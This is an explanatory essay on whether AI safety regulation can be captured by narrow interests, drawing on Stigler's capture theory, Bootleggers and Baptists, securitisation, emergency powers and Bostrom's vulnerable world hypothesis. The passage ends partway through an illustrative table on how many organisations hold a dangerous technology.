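# Capture of AI development by narrow interests in the name of safety: theory, historical cases and the present dispute

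## What does it mean to capture a technology in the name of safety?

Regulatory capture occurs when the interests a policy should govern influence it so that the outcome is against the public interest. In capture under a safety claim, also called capture with a safety veneer, the beneficiaries or their allies justify the policy as protection from danger. In an invented example, a country has six makers of gas heaters, and badly made heaters poison a few families every winter. The largest maker holds the patent on an automatic shut-off valve. Its engineers draft a safety standard that requires the valve in every new heater, and the ministry adopts it almost word for word. Deaths fall, but within three years four of the other makers have closed and a heater costs twice as much.

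The danger was real, the valve worked, and the firm that wrote the rule profited greatly from it. Whether this counts as capture depends on facts missing from the story, such as whether a cheaper sensor would have saved the same families. The dispute over artificial intelligence is similar. Some leading developers warn that their own technology could cause a catastrophe and ask governments for rules, while their critics suspect that those rules would leave the same developers in control.

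### An older meaning and a wider one

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit, contrary to the common view that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. He allowed exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought them unusual. An industry can ask the state for cash, fixed prices, measures against substitute products, or control over who may enter the market. Stigler thought control over entry was usually worth more than cash, because newcomers would soon arrive to share any subsidy. He predicted that every industry or occupation with enough political power would try to control entry.

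Readers now treat Stigler's article as the origin of the idea of regulatory capture, although the phrase does not occur in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Even sympathetic readers do not accept all of the article. An anniversary essay at ProMarket lists the article's famous sentence first among its "five core weaknesses", arguing that Stigler overclaims.

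*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on several earlier accounts to give a more exact definition: capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers brings about a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. By this definition, a bad law that no company pushed for is not capture, and neither is a good law that a company lobbied for, even if it also suits the company. Wei and colleagues add that some industry influence is desirable, since officials often lack the technical knowledge that companies have. Capture also doesn't require bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists more ordinary routes: industry's greater expertise, its power to set the agenda, and the “revolving door” through which people move between companies and government.

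The weak point of the definition is "the public interest". People who disagree about what AI regulation is for will also disagree about which outcomes go against the public interest, and Wei and colleagues identified 14 different goals for AI regulation in 17 expert interviews.

Most people who write about AI still use "capture" in something close to Stigler's sense, according to Wei and colleagues. They mean that incumbents (the firms already established in a market) back strict requirements to raise a barrier to entry, a cost that newcomers must bear and established firms either avoid or can bear more easily. Dickinson (2026) uses this reasoning in *Law Proofing the Future* to argue against writing new laws for each new technology. He argues that the benefits of such laws go to a few large firms while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else, so the large firms have a stronger reason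 to organise. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules that should constrain them.

Current scholarship also counts the opposite outcome as capture, when an industry gets a rule weakened, unenforced or dropped. Both kinds of capture can harm the same parties. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* objects to a loosening of European rules on sensitive data because small firms would struggle to show that their safeguards were "appropriate", while dominant firms could go ahead at scale. A company can therefore be accused of capture both for supporting a safety law and for opposing one. Some accusers have interests of their own, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of accusations that seem to serve the accuser. Their examples include statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

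### Models, weights, licences and evaluators

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts by training it on data. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time. European law classes these as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

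Many developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. Mistral, a French developer that releases open-weight models and so has a commercial reason to defend them, argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that customers can build in the controls they need, whereas "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk. But a developer cannot recall weights once other people have copied them, so a rule that requires lasting control over a model's use may rule out publishing the weights.

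Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before it trained or released certain models. The approving body is whoever decides that a product, firm or person is safe enough. It might be a government agency, and it might rely on third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or inspect its safety practices. Both arrangements can catch dangers that a developer would miss or hide, but they also give somebody the power to keep others out.

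### Four things that look alike

**Strict rules that favour their sponsor.** This is Stigler's pattern, justified on safety grounds. A company cites a danger, asks for a strict rule, and gains because its rivals cannot meet it. An AI example would be a licence for frontier models that requires tests only the companies behind the proposal could afford. Even then, the sponsor's gain would meet only half of the definition of capture, because the tests might benefit the public enough to justify their cost.

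**Safetywashing** is when a company presents work or commitments as safety measures though they do little to reduce danger, often in the hope of avoiding binding rules. *Beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one way to do this, which is to set up a safety team, show it to journalists, and give it little power. An AI developer would be safetywashing if it promised to pause at some danger threshold, cited the promise to lawmakers as a reason not to legislate, and abandoned it as the threshold came near.

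Something like the last step has happened. Axios reported that in July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, but they worked largely from published policies, so the finding does not rest on their outlook alone. It does not show whether the companies meant the commitments when they made them.

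Companies can also use real safety work to avoid regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, study how they use model evaluations in policy arguments. When the US government asked for comments in 2023, OpenAI suggested that officials should help to mature the "nascent" practice of testing models for risks. Yew and Judge argue that such appeals shift attention from legal duties to voluntary standards that the industry controls. They do not claim that the tests are useless, and the practice was in fact immature. Voluntary standards may also later become law. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, by Wildeford, cites aviation, where company practices became binding rules over decades.

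Researchers use the word "safetywashing" more narrowly. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as misrepresenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. The paper scored several dozen models' general capability on twelve standard tests, then measured how closely the models' ranking on safety benchmarks followed those scores. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences. That was higher than the average correlation among the capability tests themselves, which was 67.5%. A developer could therefore improve its "alignment" result just by building a more capable model.

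AI safety, unlike carbon emissions, has no agreed metric. A commenter on the Forum post therefore feared that people would use "safety-washing" to attack anyone with a different view of the problem, and the post's author conceded the point. The term fits best when someone can name the danger and show that the safety measure does little to reduce it.

**Open lobbying against rules.** A company may say that a safety rule costs too much or slows progress. An AI example is the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required documentation and review from the largest developers. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says that large parts of the industry opposed the bill with all their might. Such a campaign can end in capture in the wider sense if it defeats a rule that the public needed, but safety is not the pretext. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*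 (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 news articles about AI policy and found that the most common justification for industry's position was that regulation stifles innovation.

**Sincere policy that goes wrong.** Even without company influence, officials can adopt a safety rule that works poorly or benefits someone they never meant to favor. Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn’t* discusses an AI example, a rule that applies only to models above a certain development cost and so misses cheap models that are just as capable. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show a less obvious case. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist firm adapts it to a particular use. If the standard is weak and binds only the specialist, the final product can be less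 safe than with no standard. A lawmaker could easily choose that rule in good faith, since it seems sensible to regulate uses and leave the underlying technology alone. Such an error is not capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. It could become capture later if those who benefited by accident lobbied to keep the rule once its fault was known.

People find methods of influence hard to tell apart. Birhane and colleagues had two team members independently read each article and label the methods in it from a list of 27. The two readers chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles out of 100 and had no label in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion. These were specialists working from shared written definitions, so an accusation of capture in a newspaper or a hearing deserves at least as much caution as their labels.

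### What can be captured, and by whom

A company can try to shape the text of a law, seek an exemption from it, or press for lax enforcement. Wei and colleagues also list agencies without the money to enforce the rules, and weak national laws that override stronger local ones. Technical standards are another target because legislators often leave the details to them. Birhane and colleagues describe companies that settle standards among themselves in a consortium, and dominant firms whose practices become the standard for everyone. An evaluator is open to influence if it depends on developers for its fees or for access to the models it tests. When a model seems too dangerous for general release, someone has to decide who may use it, so access to the technology itself becomes a target.

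Groups other than firms can also capture a technology. Stigler wrote about industries, occupations and any "other group of like-minded people" that manages to use the state for its own purposes. That would include a profession that reserves a task for its members or a political faction with a cause. *Brainrot* (2026) likewise defines capture to include regulators who serve "other special interest groups" besides the industry they oversee. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many more groups outside the technology industry than within it.

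States fit the definition less well, because a ministry that takes control of a technology has no separate regulator to influence, but we can still ask whose interest the control serves. In 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which presents the company as a security danger, in a dispute related to the terms on which the government may use AI. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts that a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The injunction is provisional and does not settle whether the department was guarding against a threat or punishing a supplier.

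### When the danger is real

A safety rule can both protect the public and enrich some firms, whether or not it has been captured. According to the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman notes that rules that improve health or safety can still weaken competition, because large firms bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. He gives the testing of new medicines as an example.

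Stigler's statistics reflect both public and private motives. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. Heavy trucks wear out roads, so the public had a reason to want the limits. So did the railways, because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. Stigler fitted an equation to the states' limits for four-wheel trucks. As he expected, states allowed heavier trucks where farms had more trucks per worker, where the average rail haul was longer, so that trucks and trains competed less, and where a larger share of highways had a high-quality surface. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states.

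A correlation of this kind shows that the rules matched certain interests, but not who persuaded whom. The evidence from Texas and Louisiana is clearer. Both states set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one, a difference that protecting the road surface could hardly explain.

If Stigler had looked only at whether the railways gained, he could not have distinguished the Texas rule from an honest limit on heavy trucks, because the railways would have gained from either. Similarly, a frontier AI developer may profit from a safety rule that the public badly needs or from one that the danger does not justify. The danger may be real in both cases, so showing capture requires evidence beyond the developer's gain.

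## Why would a company want strict safety rules for its own industry?

Companies usually complain about the cost of following strict rules. A company that asks for one anyway may be afraid of an accident. It may also expect the rule to hurt its competitors more than it hurts the company itself. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, economists explained how a company can profit from such a rule, mostly by studying industries in which safety was a side issue, such as oil refining and road haulage.

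### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler began with the American government's limits on oil imports, which by his figures raised the country's bill for petroleum products by $5 billion a year or more. The official reason was national defence, since a country at war needs its own supply. Stigler replied that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the extra money. And if the oil companies simply wanted to be richer, $2.5 billion in cash would have suited them just as well. His explanation for the quotas was again that newcomers would have claimed a share of any cash.

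Stigler found that regulators kept new firms out of other industries too. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines, had admitted no new trunk lines (carriers on the main long-distance routes) since its creation in 1938. The number of interstate trucking firms fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, although road freight grew enormously. By the time Stigler wrote, truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates. Defenders of such limits sometimes argued that large carriers are safer, but Stigler thought there was no respectable argument of this kind for trucking.

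Stigler attributed all of this to political incentives, not to wicked officials. Economists often denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucking, for favouring the railways. Stigler thought their complaint made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. The commissioners served the people whose political support they depended on, and he expected new commissioners to do the same until that support changed.

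### Why the losers rarely stop it

The United States had a little over 200 million people at the time, so the oil quotas cost each of them about $25 a year. Stigler was sure that an informed public would have voted the quotas down. But voters only choose a representative every few years to settle hundreds of questions, and on most of them, finding out who is right would take a voter more effort than the answer is worth. Parties need votes and money, which an industry can help supply, and a legislator who turns down ten large industries will face ten determined opponents at the next election.

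Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why this imbalance is so common. Everyone in a group benefits from a successful campaign, including those who gave nothing to it, so each member has a reason to let the others pay. Almost everyone does so in a group of millions of consumers, but if five companies each stand to gain $20 million a year, one of them might pay for the whole campaign and still profit. Stigler held that compact groups of producers tend to win these contests, a view that an essay at ProMarket (2021) traces to Olson.

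Stigler wrote that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour, and he offered only as a plausible conjecture that a more concentrated industry can spend more on a campaign. He also tested, for eleven occupations from barbers to veterinarians, whether states licensed an occupation earlier where it made up more of the workforce and where more of its members lived in large cities, which should make them easier to organise. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. Many of the other thirteen went the opposite way, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

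Most of veterinarians' customers are livestock farmers, who can organise too. States with more livestock per rural resident licensed veterinarians later. The size of the public's loss may therefore matter less than whether some of the losers form a compact group.

### When a higher cost is an advantage

The state can also help an established firm without shutting anyone out, by making business more expensive for its competitors. *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a 1983 article by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, analysed this strategy. A firm can profit from a cost that falls on its whole industry if the increase in its rivals' costs pushes the market price up by more than the firm's own cost per unit does. The rivals don't have to close, and the firm doesn't have to lose money first, as it would if it tried to ruin them by selling below cost. In the invented case of the gas heaters, the largest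 maker held the patent on the compulsory valve, so it could also charge its rivals a royalty on every heater they sold.

A safety rule that costs every firm the same amount can still favour the largest. Suppose a rule requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on tests and paperwork, and that each developer kept 10% of its revenue as profit before the rule took effect. A lawmaker then proposes to exempt firms with revenue below $500 million.

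| Annual revenue | Profit before the rule | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million | 20% | 0% |
| $499 million | $49.9 million | 2% | 0% |
| $501 million | $50.1 million | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without the exemption, the smallest firm would owe twice its yearly profit and would probably close or sell itself, so the rule would protect the largest firm from small newcomers. The largest could recover its $10 million by raising prices 0.1% if it kept its sales, which is easier once a low-priced competitor has gone.

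With the exemption, the $50 million firm pays nothing and has a slight advantage over every larger firm. The firm just over the line pays 2% of its revenue, twenty times the giant's rate. So the rule still protects the giant, but now from mid-sized companies, which are probably closer to challenging it than a start-up is. The exemption also gives a growing firm a reason to stay under the line. A firm with revenue of $499 million makes a profit of $49.9 million, and once it crosses the line it needs revenue of about $599 million to make that much again. Its owners may decide to stay small or sell to the giant.

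A company that proposes such a threshold can fairly reply that the rule doesn't stop anyone from starting up, but it still has to show that new firms can catch up with established ones under the rule. The effect of the jump in cost at the threshold depends on its size, since many firms could survive a cost of 2% but very few could survive 20%. A charge that rose gradually with revenue would avoid the jump. An exemption can also reduce safety, as with the rule that misses cheap but capable models.

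An exemption for firms below a certain size doesn't prove that the rule's sponsor was being generous, because the small firms may have won it themselves. Stigler noticed that small firms do better in politics than in the market, because legislators respond to the number of firms as well as their size. When officials first allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%.

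Banking shows how hard such effects are to measure. According to the Conversable Economist, the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms made American banks safer through rules with high fixed costs, and many small banks then left the market. But small banks had already been disappearing for decades, so the rules can account for only part of the decline.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A firm that openly asks for protection from its competitors will get little sympathy. It can do better by supporting a rule that others want for moral reasons, as Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. The theory's name comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support such a law because they think Sunday drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it closes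 their lawful competitors for a day.

The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public. The bootleggers supply money and persistence, and they have a strong interest in the details. An enforced ban on Sunday drinking would please the Baptists but ruin the bootleggers, whereas a law that stops only legal sellers leaves the bootleggers their customers. The Baptists may not notice the difference, or may accept the weaker law as better than none.

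Yandle wrote that industry and labour both want regulators to shelter them from competitors, new technology and any loss that would threaten profits or jobs, in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025). A well-drafted rule can do all this while citizens believe it exists only for the public's benefit. By 1999 he had come to think that social regulation lasts when two very different groups demand it, according to Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014).

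The two groups don't have to conspire or even meet, and the Baptists might be appalled to learn who else supports the law. They only have to press the same legislator for the same vote. The arrangement works better when the Baptists are sincere, because their sincerity makes the argument convincing. A campaigner for a safety rule can therefore be honest while others profit from it, and evidence of one does little to rule out the other.

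In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that his 1983 article leaves out voters, although an angry public can push through a rule that no bootlegger wanted. The theory also doesn't account for changes in which moral arguments win. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by an economist who had served in several administrations, found that the winning kind can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. A government that cares most about growth may listen to a moral case for removing rules, and some firms will profit from that too.

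### Why AI may be unusually prone to capture

In 2024 Yandle applied the theory to AI himself, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. His example was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in May 2023 recommended to a Senate committee that an agency license AI systems and revoke the licences of developers that did not meet safety standards. Altman also signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yandle treated this as the Baptist's part and allowed that Altman might be sincere ("who can know?"). But he also saw a potential bootlegger, since a company that helps write the standards gets a head start on everyone who must meet them later. Microsoft backed licensing too, soon after Altman's testimony, and its president, Brad Smith, compared it to a driving test.

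This use of the theory is looser than the original. The Baptists and the bootleggers were different people, and the Baptists gained only the law they wanted. If one executive plays both parts, his moral argument carries less weight as evidence, and the case for the rule depends more on people with no stake in the company.

Yandle expected AI governance to become a permanent round of meetings between developers, officials and interest groups, and this worried him more than licensing did. The meetings would include "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products together with regulators. Competitors could learn what the others were building and lose their reason to race each other to a better product. He thought conventional binding rules, for all their faults, would at least leave companies free to compete within them. His article is a forecast, though, and does not identify a developer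 that such arrangements had kept out of the market.

Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, which Metcalf defines as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. He accepts that researchers, politicians and the public support safety rules for AI, but he argues for caution because few authors have described in detail what captured rules would do. According to Dickinson, Metcalf thinks AI and other high-tech industries are especially exposed to capture because of rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources.

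Each of these fits the older theory. If the technology changes every few months, officials must keep rewriting the rules, and each rewrite gives companies another chance to influence them. Developers know things about their own models that officials can learn only by asking. And when a few companies hold most of the money, chips and skilled staff, they form the sort of small group that Olson described. All three are reasons to expect companies to influence the rules, but they would help a company that wanted weak rules just as much as one that wanted strict ones.

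The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets and limited government, identifies competition as a motive for wanting strict rules. It describes a market in which five or six companies take turns in the lead, about ten others follow close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by some 80% since 2023. Established firms under that pressure might well seek protection from the state, and they already have lobbyists, while the entrepreneurs who would compete with them have not yet founded their companies. R Street says that many safety advocates are undoubtedly sincere, but it expects firms that want to raise rivals' costs to use the advocates' concerns as cover. It prefers private standards and insurance to public regulation, but the risk of capture is not enough to justify that preference, since established companies can dominate private standards too.

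Metcalf's point about concentrated resources is in some tension with R Street's point about fierce competition, although a market can have both. A handful of companies can organise easily, but if they are rivals they may not want the same rule. A testing requirement that suits a developer with a large safety staff could hurt one that competes on price or publishes its weights.

### Where the theory fits badly

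A company's motive for supporting a rule is weak evidence of whether the rule does harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* uses a mathematical model to show that a badly designed standard can make a product less safe, but that better-designed rules can increase safety and leave both the developer and the specialist firm better off. A firm that would spend more on safety if others did the same has a good reason to want a rule that binds them all. An accident at one careless firm can also frighten customers away from the whole industry. And a company may support a moderate rule now because it fears a harsher one later. R Street counts this among the motives for capture, though the moderate rule may be the better one.

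A bigger difficulty is that companies often oppose strict rules. Birhane and colleagues found that companies' usual complaint is that such rules stifle innovation. If heavy compliance costs reliably protected the largest firms, we would expect those firms to complain less.

Stigler's article describes some drawbacks of regulation for the regulated industry. Regulation causes delay, and he cited an estimate that federal reviews made gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 percent more expensive than gas sold within a state. It also gives outsiders a say in how the industry operates. Regulators spread television channels over many small communities when a different allocation would have earned broadcasters more, and railways had to fight to close lines that lost money. A company that asks for regulation can't be sure of controlling what the regulator does later. And if a rule applies only to the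 most capable AI models, the leading developers pay to comply while their less advanced competitors don't, which reverses the advantage in the compliance example.

These points are reasonable, but they weaken the theory. If self-interest would explain a company's opposition to a rule as well as its support, it explains very little. Stigler avoided this problem in his study of truck weights by predicting which states would have looser limits before he looked at the figures. Someone who accuses an AI company of capture could do the same by working out from the text of a bill which companies would gain, then checking whether those companies supported it.

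Events soon after Stigler wrote also counted against his theory. Congress opened the airlines to competition in 1978 and loosened the controls on trucking in 1980, so two of his best examples of protected industries lost much of their protection within ten years. The airlines had valued that protection, and Yandle remarked in 1983 that some airline executives wanted relief from the uncertainties of a world without regulated prices. A defender of the theory can answer that the protection was no longer worth much by the time it was removed, because airlines that could not compete on fares had spent their profits on competing in other ways. That is harder to believe of trucking, where thousands of applicants a year were still seeking certificates when Stigler wrote. Compact, well-organised industries can evidently lose, even to a public whose members each have little at stake.

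Most scholars who have responded to Stigler accept his mechanism but not his claim that it operates "as a rule". Carrigan and Coglianese credit him with discrediting the idea that regulation arises solely to correct market failures, a much weaker claim than that industries acquire it for themselves. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, generalised the theory in 1976. In his version, politicians want support from consumers as well as producers, so they give an industry some of what it asks for but seldom all of it. A safety law could therefore help the public and also give the industry that backed it an excessive benefit.

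Other critics doubt that industry usually wins. In an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), the legal scholar Richard Epstein agrees that interest-group politics still thrives but adds, in his title, that "industry often comes second".

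## How can a safety argument justify putting control in few hands?

Stigler and Yandle described bargaining within ordinary politics, where a measure needs votes and its opponents get a hearing. But people who believe their survival is at stake may quickly accept measures they would normally reject. A government can then take far more control over a technology, or give someone else far more, than an ordinary lobbying campaign could win.

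### From a warning to exceptional powers

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the classic account of this process, which it calls securitisation. A speaker declares that something the audience values, such as the state, a culture, an economy or the whole species, faces an existential threat. The speaker warns that the point of no return is near and offers a way out. If the audience accepts this, measures outside normal politics become permissible, such as secret budgets, detention without trial or a ban on research.

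Declaring a threat is only a "securitising move", and many such moves fail because they persuade nobody. A move is more likely to succeed when the speaker holds a position of authority and the threat resembles something people already fear. The size of the threat doesn't by itself determine whether a move succeeds. In the first half of 2020, about half of the world's states declared a state of emergency over COVID-19, although all of them faced the same virus.

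Securitisation theory explains the political effects of claiming that something is an existential threat, but does not assess whether the claim is true. Showing that politicians have securitised AI therefore does not show that AI is safe. Buzan and his co-authors did think that societies should usually deal with problems through ordinary politics, because an emergency cuts short the arguments through which people discover their mistakes.

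Later scholars, including Thierry Balzacq, complained that the theory defines the audience too vaguely. For AI, the audience could be a head of government and a dozen advisers, who can act without persuading the public. The statement on extinction risk that Sam Altman signed in 2023 addressed a far larger audience, but it called only for governments and others to treat the risk as a priority and named no exceptional measure.

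### How temporary control becomes permanent

Officials often have an honest reason for secrecy. A full description of how to cause a disaster may help someone cause it, so they publish a summary or nothing at all. But secrecy is also convenient for officials. The sociologist Max Weber observed early in the twentieth century that bureaucracies protect their position by hiding what they know, and that they hide far more than they need to.

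Everyone else then has to defer to the few who hold the information. If a legislator doubts that the danger justifies the budget, the people whose funding is at stake will reply that the evidence is classified. They may be honest, but an outsider cannot easily tell. Over time the group may also stop hearing doubts from within, because people who think the danger is exaggerated are unlikely to apply for jobs there.

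The powers may then outlast the emergency. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a "ratchet" in which government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to its earlier size. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four presidential declarations of emergency were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of March 1933, and that some 470 provisions of law gave the president extraordinary powers in an emergency. Congress responded in 1976 with a law under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Renewal proved easy, and every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the emergency he declared over Iran in November 1979.

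A government may keep an emergency power for a long time without abusing it, because some dangers last. The organisations it builds under an emergency decree may also matter more than the decree itself. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy: emergency powers, a growing apparatus of repression, and a populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively puts more weight on the growth of the state and the damage to democratic politics than on emergency powers, and it warns that the subject lacks a robust body of evidence.

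### What happens to democracies under emergency rule

*When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), by the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, was the first statistical test of whether states of emergency are associated with democratic decline. It covered 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, and combined two sources on declared emergencies with ratings of each democracy from the Varieties of Democracy project, which collects the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. The ratings showed 54 episodes in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down.

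After allowing for economic development, inequality and other factors, they estimated that a democracy was 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. In their second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), the figure rose to 75%. Both figures are relative. If a democracy's risk of decline in an ordinary year were 2%, a 75% increase would bring it to 3.5%, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting harm. They also reported, in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), that 86% of declines coinciding with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. That percentage covers only countries already in serious decline, so it does not apply to the typical emergency.

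It is harder to show that states of emergency cause democratic decline. A leader who intends to dismantle a democracy has good reason to declare an emergency, and the crisis that prompts the declaration may itself damage democracy. Turkey illustrates both problems. After the failed coup of 2016, President Erdoğan's government used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs, by Good Authority's count. But his opponents had already accused him of undermining democracy for years, and the coup attempt was itself a serious crisis. In 2019 Lührmann and Rooney compared a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness as well as a cause of further harm. Their second edition makes a stronger causal claim, though it still relies on observational data.

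Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* distinguishes between kinds of emergency in consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018. Democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over domestic man-made events, but not with those declared over natural disasters. Leaders cannot cause natural disasters, so if emergency powers were harmful in themselves, some harm should probably have appeared after those emergencies too. The powers may be dangerous mainly when a leader can name a human enemy. Peltz also found abuse less likely where a country had an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

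Counts of declared emergencies miss governments that obtain similar powers in other ways. The Israel Democracy Institute says that in India under Narendra Modi, the president, acting for the government, issued so many quasi-emergency orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. None of these studies is about technology, but a government that took control of AI on safety grounds would be responding to a man-made danger, the kind Peltz found associated with decline.

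### The vulnerable world

People who ask for exceptional powers might be right about the danger, even though all of this is a reason to distrust them. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) gives the fullest argument that some technologies could require such powers. Bostrom compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We cannot put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black one by luck.

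Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb later turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If a government had closed every physics department, thousands of expelled students would have tried to guess the reason. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, many cities are destroyed, and the authorities then ban materials as common as glass and enforce the ban with informers, police raids and execution on the spot.

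The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and they have no reliable way to solve the most serious coordination problems among themselves. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts the death of at least 15% of the world's population, for example, as devastation.

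He also considers dangers other than a lone killer. A technology could make it rational for a state to strike first, and he names AI as one possible source of such an incentive. A technology could also give millions of people a reason to do things that each cause a little damage but together ruin everyone. Or it could have a hidden flaw that nobody notices in time.

Bostrom rejects most of the possible remedies as general solutions. Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and, in his view, itself a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would achieve little, because for some technologies one destroyer is enough. He guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk from individuals by only 5 or 10%.

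He is left with policing good enough to catch nearly every plotter and global governance strong enough to bind every state. He illustrates what the policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would be needed because a single state that refused to watch its citizens could be the source of a pathogen that kills billions. Neither capacity could be ready within days of a dangerous discovery, so governments would have to build both in advance, perhaps leaving the surveillance mostly unused until they needed it.

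Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody should feel confident it is false. He also declines to judge the overall balance of arguments. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If "a sufficiently pernicious ideology or special interest group" captured a world government justified on safety grounds, political progress might end, because the regime could forbid experiments that would show people a better way.

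The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in technology say that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing this for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worried that extreme cases make bad law. Bostrom's argument does not need a trend, since one dangerous discovery would be enough. But without a trend it is very hard to estimate the probability of such a discovery, and Bostrom himself says that the strength of the case for surveillance depends on that probability.

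### Twenty holders or one

Some people who worry about catastrophe want fewer organisations to hold a dangerous technology because each additional holder can add to the risk. Suppose that 20 organisations hold it and that each independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. The chance that all 20 avoid causing one is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 18%.

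With a single holder, the chance of catastrophe would be only the original 1%, but that holder might abuse its monopoly. The following figures are invented, and they give abuse the same weight as catastrophe.

| Who holds the technology | Chance of catastrophe or abuse |
|---|---|
| 20 independent holders, 1% each | 18.2% |
| 20 independent holders, 0.1% each | 2.0% |
| 20 independent holders racing each other, 2% each | 33.2% |
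| 20 holders in four groups of five, each group failing as one with a 1% chance | 3.9% |
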